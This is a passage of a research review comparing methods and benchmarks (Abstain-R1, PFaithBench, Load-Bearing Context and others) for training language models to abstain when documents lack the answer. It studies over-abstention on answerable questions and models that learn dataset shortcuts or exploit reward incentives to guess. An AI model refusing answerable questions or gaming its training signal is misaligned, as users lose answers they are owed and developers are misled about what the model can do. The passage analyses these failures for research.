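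In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reward a model for correctly judging whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question. They replaced the supporting passages in half of the training examples with similar but unhelpful ones. A reply in the right format earns 0.5 points, and a correct judgement earns 1 more. If the passages are sufficient, the model can also earn a bonus for quoting the evidence and answering accurately.

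This bonus biases the model towards answering. If the model can expect a bonus of 1, calling the passages sufficient has the higher expected reward whenever the probability that they are sufficient exceeds one third.

When the passages are insufficient, the model has to mark its reply as relying on its own knowledge. It may still give an answer, but the answer does not affect the reward. For the incomplete lease, "30 days" with such a warning would earn the same reward as no answer. This is acceptable under the looser standard but is still over-answering under the document-only standard.

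### Abstain-R1: explaining what is missing

In *Abstain-R1* (April 2026), Liang, Zhai and Kang trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, to abstain and then explain what it would need in order to answer.

Training began with a cold start on about 4,600 examples. The questions came from parts of AbstentionBench and covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, wrote the reasoning and responses.

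The reinforcement learning stage used mathematics problems, about 30% of which were unanswerable because they were incomplete. In one, the model is told that cos(arctan *x*) = *x* and must find *x*² + *y*, but *y* is never defined. The model should abstain and point out that *y* is missing. The problems came with no separate document to search for evidence.

Every response in the required format earns 1 point, and its content earns the following:

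| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| Abstains and correctly explains what is missing | −1 | 1 |
| Abstains with a wrong explanation | −1 | 0.3 |

A small judge model compares the explanation with a reference. If the lease were a training example, "I don't know. The lease does not give a notice period" should earn the full point, while an abstention that asked for the rent would earn 0.3. Trust-Align, by contrast, trains a model to use the same apology every time.

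This reward differs sharply from the one Kalai and colleagues recommend, because it doesn't penalize an invented answer but deducts a point for an unnecessary abstention. Suppose a model expects to get half of the answerable questions right. If it can correctly explain what is missing, abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering only when the question is more than 60% likely to be unanswerable. If its explanation would be wrong, the threshold rises to 83%. When a question is answerable but too hard for the model, guessing always has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The reward therefore trains Abstain-R1 to detect missing information, but gives it no incentive to acknowledge the limits of its own ability.

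#### Results and ablations

The main test, Abstain-Test, has about 2,900 questions. It includes reading comprehension, but the overall scores combine this with mathematics and other subjects, so they don't show how well the model abstains when given a document. In the table, the first two columns of figures cover answerable questions and the last two cover unanswerable ones.

| Model | Correct | Over-abstained | Abstained | Abstained and explained correctly |
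|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, five examples in the prompt | 50.4% | 23.2% | 59.2% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, cold start only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, five examples in the prompt | 70.8% | 15.0% | 66.2% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.6% | 8.5% | 52.2% | 46.5% |

The untrained model abstained twice as often on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones. After training, Abstain-R1 abstained more often on the unanswerable ones, and its rate of abstaining on answerable questions rose by only 1.6 points. It abstained on more of the unanswerable questions than DeepSeek-R1 did, a far larger reasoning model, but it also abstained on answerable questions more than twice as often and answered many fewer questions correctly.

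Much of the improvement didn't require reinforcement learning. Five worked examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised the small model's abstention rate from 9.4% to 59.2%. Compared with the cold start alone, reinforcement learning raised abstention on unanswerable questions by about 16 points and correct explanations by about 18, but over-abstention also rose by 3.1 points.

Liang and colleagues also changed parts of the training:

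| Version | Correct | Over-abstained | Abstained | Abstained and explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No cold start | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| No reward for explanations | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| No penalty for over-abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| No unanswerable training questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

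Without the cold start, the model learned to abstain but rarely gave a correct explanation. This fits how GRPO works. The untrained model explained correctly only 0.6% of the time, so most groups would have contained no good explanation to reward. Most of the improvement in explanations came from the cold start, and the reward for explanations added only about 5 points.

In the last row, the model trained without unanswerable questions scored 10 points higher on correct answers than Abstain-R1. The claim by Liang and colleagues that their method preserves performance on answerable questions therefore holds only relative to the starting model.

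They also used two tests that were not used in training. On Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice test, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, and over-abstention rose from 15.3% to 16.8%. On SelfAware, whose questions come without documents, abstention rose from 82.3% to 91.4%. They report no over-abstention rate for SelfAware, so part of that gain could come from abstaining more often on all questions.

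### When no search can find the answer

A model with a search tool can keep looking before it decides to abstain, but some questions have no answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup. The researchers supplied no documents, so the models had to answer from memory or search for themselves.

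Across nine models, search raised the average share of answerable questions answered correctly from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the average abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 53.6% to 47.7%. These abstention averages are calculated from the individual scores; the paper prints 54.7% for the average without search. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for more than half of the fall, dropping from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi-K2 abstained slightly more often with search.

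The search results made a much larger difference. Xie and colleagues used a judge model to sort the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. Six models abstained 16–20% of the time when they found only the first kind, and 89–99% when they found only the second. The questions in the two groups may also differ in other ways, so the documents may not explain the whole gap.

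Only 13–22% of the documents that the searches returned for these questions pointed out that the answer was missing. Similarly, a lease will almost never state that it sets no notice period.

For the six models tested, prompts with examples of appropriate abstention raised abstention on unanswerable questions from 50.2% to 63.4%, while correct answers on answerable ones fell slightly, from 71.4% to 69.6%. That fall includes any new abstentions on answerable questions but doesn't count them separately. Adding to the search collection documents that say an answer is unavailable raised abstention by only 3.6 points, possibly because these documents often didn't rank highly in the searches.

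### Setting the reward by the difficulty of the question

*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, July 2026) proposed abstention-aware reinforcement learning, which trains a search agent by giving it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and an abstention reward adjusted for each question. The agent searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the tests again supply no document.

The calculation begins with *p*, the agent's success rate on the question before this training. If that rate is below 0.05, the method uses 0.05 instead. The basic reward for abstaining is

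R = 1 − p^γ

where γ, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose *p* is 0.25. With γ = 1 the reward for abstaining is 0.75, so the agent should abstain. With γ = 0.2 it is 1 − 0.25^0.2 = 0.24, just below the 0.25 that answering earns on average, so the agent should answer.

The expected reward for answering in this example is 0.25, but Zhang, Fan and colleagues treat it as *p*^γ, which is 0.76. Raising *p* to a power doesn't make the agent right more often, so they overstate the case for answering.

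#### Correcting the rate during training

The method then adjusts the reward if the agent abstains too often or too rarely across a batch of questions. Let *m* be the expected abstention rate, which is the average of 1 − *p*^γ over the batch, and let *a* be the actual rate. The relative excess is

E = (a − m) / m

The largest possible excess, when the agent abstains on everything, is E_max = (1 − m) / m. The final reward for abstaining is

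- R − (E / E_max)(R + 1) if the agent abstains too often;
- R − E(1 − R) if it abstains too rarely. Here E is negative, so the reward rises.

For the question with R = 0.24, an expected abstention rate of 25% gives these rewards:

| Actual abstention rate | E | Reward for abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.6 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.24 |
| 40% | 0.6 | −0.01 |

At an actual rate of 40%, abstaining earns slightly less than a wrong answer. At 10%, the agent should answer only if it is at least about 70% likely to be right. The method rounds a running average of E to keep the reward from fluctuating.

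The agent earns a separate reward for citing documents that cover the facts needed for the answer. An abstention that cites nothing would presumably score poorly on this, so these figures may understate the incentive to answer.

#### Results of the search agent

The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 successful searches by a larger model (a cold start), then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 questions. The table averages the results on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, with wrong answers calculated as the remainder.

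| Reward for abstaining | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 19.3% |
| Adjusted, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |
| Adjusted, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 15.9% |

The adjusted reward with γ = 0.2 and the fixed reward of 0.2 led to almost the same share of wrong answers, but the adjusted one kept 4.1 points more right answers.

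These scores don't show whether the agent had found enough evidence when it abstained, so they can't be used to calculate an exact over-abstention rate. Compared with no reward, the adjusted reward with γ = 0.2 raised abstentions by 18.0 points and lowered correct answers by 2.3 points. If nothing else changed, about one in eight of the new abstentions replaced a correct answer.

Without a cold start, even a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining made the agent abstain 99.9% of the time. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably contributed, because when a group contained only wrong answers and abstentions, it made the 0.05 reward push the agent towards abstaining as strongly as a reward of 1 would have. The adjusted reward avoided this collapse. With γ = 0.2, the agent answered 45.9% of questions correctly and abstained on 24.6%.

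Adding unanswerable questions to the training data while rewarding only right answers was also unreliable. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, the agent abstained on 52.2% of test questions without a cold start but on only 1.8% with one. The agent almost never abstained after the cold start, so GRPO would have had few abstentions to reinforce.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. Each cell below gives the shares of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers, in that order.

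| Dataset | No reward for abstaining | Adjusted reward, γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 67.4% / 0.3% / 32.3% | 68.4% / 9.7% / 21.9% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.1% / 3.0% / 37.9% | 50.8% / 34.1% / 15.1% |
| MuSiQue | 39.2% / 0.3% / 60.5% | 39.5% / 13.7% / 46.8% |

Right answers became less common only on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where more than a quarter of the new abstentions seem to have replaced right answers. The agent abstained two and a half times as often on 2WikiMultiHopQA as on MuSiQue, even though MuSiQue is the hardest of the three datasets and the agent still answered almost half of its questions wrongly. This suggests that abstention did not closely follow the agent's ability. Questions in 2WikiMultiHopQA follow templates, which may make it easier for the agent to recognize that a search has failed.

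## PFaithBench: the same question with and without its evidence

A model can learn to abstain on certain kinds of question without checking whether the evidence is there. The search agent's frequent abstentions on the template-based questions of 2WikiMultiHopQA may be an example. PFaithBench, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, tests for this by pairing every question with two nearly identical contexts, one sufficient and one insufficient. The model should answer with the first and abstain with the second, so a model that uses only the question to decide whether to abstain will get one of the two wrong.

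One question asks when Massachusetts first required children to be educated in schools. The sufficient passage mentions "compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852". The insufficient version omits the place and the date but keeps the rest, including four Supreme Court cases from 1923 to 1976. The years of these cases, like the 60 days in the tenant's lease, are the right kind of answer but refer to something other than what the question asks about.

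### Removing the evidence

The benchmark has 3,344 pairs in four subsets.

| Subset | Source | Pairs | How the insufficient context differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA | 1,000 | An irrelevant passage replaces a supporting one |
| Single-hop | SQuAD | 762 | A model removes or blurs the evidence |
| Original | ConFiQA, true passages | 791 | A model removes or blurs the evidence |
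| Counterfactual | ConFiQA, altered passages | 791 | A model removes or blurs the evidence |

ConFiQA gives each question two passages, one that is true and one that supports a false answer. In one counterfactual passage, the singer Camila Cabello's native language is Catalan instead of Spanish.

For the last three subsets, Qwen3-32B edited the passages much as GPT-4o did for FaithEval. Two postgraduate students then kept only the rewrites that no longer supported an answer, which were 76.2% of the single-hop rewrites and 79.1% of those from ConFiQA. More than a fifth of the automatic rewrites therefore failed, though Zhang and colleagues present these rates as a sign that the process works well. Nobody checked the training examples by hand, so if a similar share of those were faulty, training sometimes penalized the model for answering from a passage that still contained the answer.

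The multi-hop subset has a different weakness. Its questions need at least two passages, and swapping one of them at random can leave the passage containing the answer in place. *MuSiQue* (2021), which introduced the dataset of that name, tested a model that could read only one passage per question and still reached an F1 of 64.8 on HotpotQA and 60.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Some of PFaithBench's insufficient contexts may therefore contain enough for a good guess or even a justified answer.

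### Scoring the pair

Another Qwen model compares each reply with the reference answer and labels it right, wrong or an abstention. It doesn't see the context, and it treats a guess after a disclaimer as an answer. From these labels, Zhang and colleagues calculate over-answering as a share of the insufficient contexts and over-abstention as a share of the sufficient ones. They add three other main measures:

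- **Leakage:** the share of insufficient contexts on which the model gives the reference answer, presumably from memory.
- **Decision accuracy:** the share of pairs in which it gives any answer from the sufficient context and abstains on the insufficient one.
- **Strict accuracy:** the same as decision accuracy, except that the answer must also be right.

If a model misreads the complete lease and answers "60 days", but abstains when the page is missing, the pair counts towards decision accuracy but not strict accuracy.

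Separate scores for the two contexts can hide a poor joint score. Suppose two systems each answer ten questions about a lease, first with the relevant page and then without it.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the page, abstains without it | 7 | 4 |
| Right with the page, answers without it | 0 | 3 |
| Abstains both times | 0 | 3 |
| Abstains with the page, answers without it | 3 | 0 |
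| **Right answers with the page** | **70%** | **70%** |
| **Abstentions without the page** | **70%** | **70%** |
| **Strict accuracy** | **70%** | **40%** |

System B gives the same kind of response to six of the ten questions whatever the lease contains, but its separate scores are identical to System A's.

Real models behave like System B. It would be strange for a model to abstain with the evidence and then answer without it, and the published scores show that this is rare. Decision accuracy equals 100% minus the over-answering rate, minus the over-abstention rate, plus the share of these reversed pairs. For Qwen3.6-27B without its thinking mode, the reversed pairs come to about 0.5%. Only very weak models produce many of them, such as Llama-3.2-1B with 11%. A good model's decision accuracy is therefore close to the lowest value that its two error rates allow.

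Joint scoring can also change which method looks better. Sato and colleagues trained a model on four contexts per question and measured how often it first favoured answering exactly when the evidence became sufficient. Their method did this for 80.7% of questions, compared with 78.1% for a rival method that had looked stronger on separate scores.

The full version of MuSiQue has included unanswerable questions and scored examples in pairs since 2021, although Zhang and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that do neither. A system gets no points for a pair unless it correctly judges whether each context is enough to answer the question. If it does, it gets its F1 on the answerable one. Paired scoring made shortcuts much less effective. The model that read only one passage fell from 35.7 on the answerable questions alone to 2.3 on the pairs, while the best full model fell from 52.3 to 34.8.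 PFaithBench extends paired scoring to simpler questions and counterfactual passages, and separates the two kinds of error.

### Which way models err

Zhang and colleagues tested 27 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They report results for 39 because they count 12 Qwen models twice, once with thinking mode on and once with it off. In thinking mode, a model writes out long reasoning before it answers. They prompted every model to use only the context, not to guess, and to reply "I don't know" if the evidence was missing.

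According to the paper's text, 35 of the 39 entries over-answered substantially more than they over-abstained, but the averages in its table give 34. Each figure below is an average over the four subsets.

| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Decision accuracy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 8.7% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.6% | 7.7% | 60.7% | 49.5% |
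| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 69.9% | 57.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 41.7% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27.9% | 6.4% | 66.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking | 56.6% | 2.1% | 41.7% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.1% | 5.6% | 62.9% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | 17.3% | 8.6% | 74.7% | 64.4% |

Larger models did not consistently over-answer less. The largest Llama and Gemma 2 models over-answered less than the 8- and 9-billion-parameter versions. But with thinking mode off, over-answering rose from 18.4% for Qwen3-8B to 33.8% for Qwen3-32B.

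Many models over-answered most often on the multi-hop subset. Gemma 4 31B, for example, answered in 38.8% of the insufficient contexts there, compared with 16–20% in the other three subsets. Models may be worse at detecting one missing link in a chain of facts, but evidence left in the contexts would produce the same pattern.

#### What leakage measures

Leakage tended to grow with model size within a family. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on memory when the context is insufficient. However, leakage includes only correct answers, and larger models store more facts. Their leakage could rise even if they answered no more often than smaller ones.

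Leakage also depends heavily on the subset. In one of the training experiments described below, Llama-3.1-8B learned to answer almost everything, so its over-answering was above 99% on all four subsets. But its leakage was 52.8% on the multi-hop questions, 30.0% on the original ConFiQA questions, 12.7% on SQuAD and 1.8% on the counterfactual questions. Some of the multi-hop leakage may not come from memory, since the remaining passages may support some of the answers.

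The low counterfactual figure follows from the definition. Given the altered passage about Camila Cabello, Llama-3.3-70B answered "Catalan", while noting in its reasoning that this seemed odd for someone born in Cuba. Without the sentence about her language, it answered "Spanish". Zhang and colleagues present this as a typical case of leakage, but their formula wouldn't count it because the reference answer in that subset is "Catalan". The average over all four subsets therefore understates how often models answer from memory.

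The link between leakage and over-answering is weaker than the paper suggests. In the five Qwen3.5 models, thinking mode raised average over-answering from 35.3% to 46.6%, but leakage fell from 8.8% to 6.9%. Most of the unsupported answers did not match the reference answer.

#### Why thinking may make it worse

Thinking mode increased over-answering in 10 of the 12 Qwen models. Qwen3.5-2B barely changed, and Qwen3.5-9B over-answered much less. The 9B result is striking because over-answering rose by more than 20 points in both the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models of the same family, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain it. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in both modes, so the comparison isn't simply between reasoning and no reasoning.

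Thinking did more harm than good for Qwen3.6-27B. It raised the share of right answers from sufficient contexts from 78.5% to 81.4%, but over-answering rose by 28.7 points. One possible explanation, according to Zhang and colleagues, is that reinforcement learning often treats a justified abstention as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues make a similar argument about tests.

Another possibility is that reasoning models notice the gap and answer anyway, as Kirichenko and colleagues had observed. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured noticing and abstaining separately, using a judge model to read the reasoning. Their questions were problems with a missing premise, so the results may not carry over fully to documents. Ordinary reinforcement learning on such problems raised the abstention rate of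 Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking from 21.1% to 63.6%. But the trained model recognized that information was missing in 77.8% of cases, so in at least 14% of all cases it noticed this and still answered.

Gu and colleagues then trained models to write a verdict on whether the question was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if the verdict was negative. The trained models abstained in nearly every case where they detected a gap, and most of the remaining failures came from not detecting one. Nobody has yet tested this training on PFaithBench. Doing so would show how much of the harm from thinking mode comes from models continuing to reason after detecting a gap.

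### Training on mismatched examples

Zhang and colleagues also used their construction process to make about 4,000 training pairs from the multi-hop datasets and SQuAD. They trained four small models with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question. The main reward is:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient context | +1 | 0 | −1 |
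| Insufficient context | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Let *u* be the probability that the context is insufficient and *p* the model's chance of being right if it is sufficient. Answering earns (1 − *u*)*p* − *u* on average, and abstaining earns 2*u* − 1, so the model should answer when

u < (1 + p) / (3 + p)

The cut-off is about 0.47 when *p* = 0.8 and still one third when *p* = 0. A model that is sure to misread the lease should therefore answer if it is more than two-thirds sure that the lease contains the notice period. The reward discourages invention when the evidence is missing, but when the context is sufficient, it scores a wrong answer higher than an abstention.

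The first experiment tested what happens when the answerable and unanswerable examples come from different datasets. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's over-answering, over-abstention and decision accuracy, in that order.

| Training data | Multi-hop test | SQuAD test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% / 6.5% / 37.7% | 45.4% / 6.0% / 49.9% |
| Multi-hop answerable, SQuAD unanswerable | 63.4% / 2.6% / 34.2% | 1.4% / 61.7% / 37.1% |
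| SQuAD answerable, multi-hop unanswerable | 3.3% / 95.6% / 2.7% | 83.2% / 1.1% / 16.0% |
| Both contexts for each question | 18.1% / 10.6% / 71.5% | 13.7% / 7.7% / 79.1% |

The third row is the clearest case of a shortcut. The model abstained on 95.6% of the multi-hop questions it could have answered, and answered 83.2% of the SQuAD questions it should have declined. It had largely learned to recognize which dataset a question came from, which is easy because multi-hop examples contain several passages and SQuAD examples contain only one.

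The training failed on the multi-hop questions, where the paired score was 2.7%, but a developer who checked only abstention would have seen a score of 96.7% and might have considered the training a success.

The mismatched sets did less harm to other models. For Qwen3-4B, both sets improved decision accuracy on the multi-hop test, from 44.1% to 56.1% and 58.4%. Paired training still did better, at 68.8%, and it gave the best decision and strict accuracy in all 16 combinations of model and subset.

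This doesn't quite prove that the pairing itself matters. The paired set differs from the others in two ways, since it includes both kinds of context from each dataset and both contexts for each question. The experiment has no set with both kinds of context from each dataset but different questions for each kind. Such a set would also remove the dataset shortcut and might work nearly as well. It would be easier to build, because developers wouldn't need two versions of every document.

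### How many examples should be answerable

A second experiment varied the share of answerable training examples. The figures below average the published results for Llama-3.1-8B over the four subsets.

| Answerable examples | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Leakage | Decision accuracy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.1% | 74.4% | 0% | 22.8% | 0% |
| 25% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 3.1% | 69.3% | 52.8% |
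| 50% | 13.1% | 14.5% | 3.4% | 73.4% | 62.2% |
| 75% | 37.4% | 5.8% | 7.9% | 57.7% | 48.8% |
| 100% | 99.6% | 0% | 24.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Training on answerable examples alone made the model answer nearly everything. Similarly, Sato and colleagues found that with ordinary fine-tuning, a model trained only on sufficient contexts never abstained. The model trained only to abstain still answered on about a quarter of the sufficient contexts, always wrongly. Those answers count toward decision accuracy but not strict accuracy.

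An even mix worked best here partly because the test is also evenly mixed. Suppose only a tenth of tenants' questions have no answer in the lease. The model trained on the 50% mix would then wrongly answer or abstain on about 14% of questions (0.1 × 13.1% + 0.9 × 14.5%), compared with about 9% for the 75% mix. The even mix would still be safer for anyone who considers an invented notice period much worse than an unnecessary abstention.

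Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stricter reward, under which a wrong answer from a sufficient context also loses a point. The model should then answer when *u* < *p* / (1 + *p*), the same rule as for scoring on SQuAD 2.0. They report the same general trend and conclude that the effect of the mix doesn't depend on the reward.

At some mixes, though, the choice of reward made a large difference. With 25% answerable examples, Llama-3.1-8B's strict accuracy on the original ConFiQA questions was 67.0% with the first reward and 1.4% with the stricter one. Under GRPO, this is probably because the stricter reward gives −1 to both wrong answers and abstentions when the context is sufficient, so the model learns nothing from a question it never gets right. With the first reward, a wrong answer still scores above an abstention, which encourages the model to keep answering. At the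 50% mix, the two rewards gave almost the same accuracy, 77.0% and 75.9%.

Zhang and colleagues report that training had little effect on the models' other abilities. After paired training, Llama-3.1-8B's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 33.4% to 38.0%, and its instruction-following score rose by about a point. But Qwen3-4B's score on a broad knowledge test fell by nearly 4 points.

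### Would the training carry over to a real lease?

Zhang and colleagues used the same process to make the training and test pairs. Every insufficient context is an edited document, while the sufficient ones are mostly untouched. A model could therefore raise its score by learning to spot signs of editing, such as a vague sentence where a precise one would be natural, or a passage unrelated to its neighbours. Those signs would be absent from a document that never contained the answer, such as a lease written without a notice period.

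The ConFiQA subsets partly test whether the gains extend beyond the training datasets, because none of their questions appeared in training. Paired training raised Llama-3.1-8B's decision accuracy from 51.0% to 80.4% on the original passages and from 42.1% to 70.2% on the counterfactual ones, so the model learned more than the peculiarities of SQuAD and the multi-hop datasets. The counterfactual result is slightly more convincing because the sufficient passages in that subset were also altered. But Qwen3-32B removed the evidence in both subsets using the same instructions as for the SQuAD training data, so the improvement could still come in part from recognizing Qwen3-32B's style.

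A better control would also remove a sentence irrelevant to the question from the sufficient contexts, and a faithful model should still answer. Sato and colleagues tested something similar by adding harmless or supporting text to contexts that already had enough evidence. Their trained model's preference for answering stayed positive, without a large drop, in only 71.9% of cases. PFaithBench has no such test, so a model that abstained after any edit to a document could score well on it.

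The benchmark's tables also contain no closed models, and their newest models date from April 2026. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) applies a paired design to eight Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT models, using 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. But it removes the right answer from the options and leaves the question answerable from its source paper, so it tests whether a model will reject a bad set of choices rather than whether it notices a gap in a document.

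### Deleting one example from a puzzle

*Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, August 2026) comes closer to PFaithBench and does include closed models. It uses 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new phrases. A puzzle is meant to contain everything the solver needs, so deleting one example can make some of its questions unanswerable.

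To find the most damaging deletion, they count how many questions depend on a word that only one example contains:

Question Damage Score of an example = the number of questions that, together with their answers, use at least one word found in no other example

In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient language of Buddhist texts, only the third example contains *hoti*, meaning "is". Two questions use that word, so the example's score is 2. In 46 of the 53 puzzles, at least one example has a score above zero. Majmudar and Filatova made two altered versions of every puzzle, one with a random example removed and one with the highest-scoring example removed. They told the models to use only the puzzle and to reply "N/A" to any question they could not solve.

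The table shows the average share of questions each model answered correctly. The last column counts puzzles on which a model answered the original but abstained or gave no output after a deletion.

| Model | Original | Random deletion | Targeted deletion | New abstentions, out of 106 altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.5% | 40.7% | 40.6% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.3% | 24.1% | 29.3% | 21 |
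| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.0% | 69.7% | 66.2% | 2 |

Claude looks the most cautious, but its abstentions don't seem to depend on the missing evidence. Of its 21 abstentions after deletions, 10 came after random deletions and 11 after targeted ones. It had also abstained on 13 original puzzles, but abstained again on only five of them after the random deletion and four after the targeted one. Much of this could be chance variation between runs.

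The small drops in accuracy are less surprising given that a deletion usually affects only a few of a puzzle's questions. The counts also cover whole puzzles, so they don't show whether a model abstained on the affected questions. PFaithBench avoids this problem by having one question per pair.

The score can also label a question unanswerable when it isn't. One of the two damaged Pali questions requires translating *rājo gāmassa devo hoti* into English. The puzzle gives the words for "king", "god" and "village", and another example shows how to form a possessive. A solver who has never seen *hoti* could still guess "The king is the village's god". The other question requires a Pali sentence containing "is", and nothing in the shortened puzzle supplies that word. Majmudar and Filatova acknowledge that the score is approximate and that solvers may recover a missing word from related forms.

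The models can also answer from memory, since the puzzles are public. With all the examples removed, the three models still got between 15% and 27% of the answers right. Majmudar and Filatova also found seven puzzles on which Gemini scored higher after a deletion that Gemini had judged would make the puzzle unsolvable. On one about Cherokee, its score rose from 70% to 90%. They suggest that recall from training may explain such cases, but they ran each version only once, so a change of that size could be luck.

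PFaithBench's most useful comparison is between judging and solving. Each model saw an original puzzle with its answers and was asked whether those answers still held for the altered version. Gemini judged 33 of the 46 puzzles with a damaging targeted deletion to be unsolvable, Claude judged 28 unsolvable, and GPT-5.4 judged half unsolvable. Judging is easier because the model can see the original, whereas a model solving the puzzle has to notice the gap unaided. Still, Gemini newly abstained on only two puzzles when it had to solve them.
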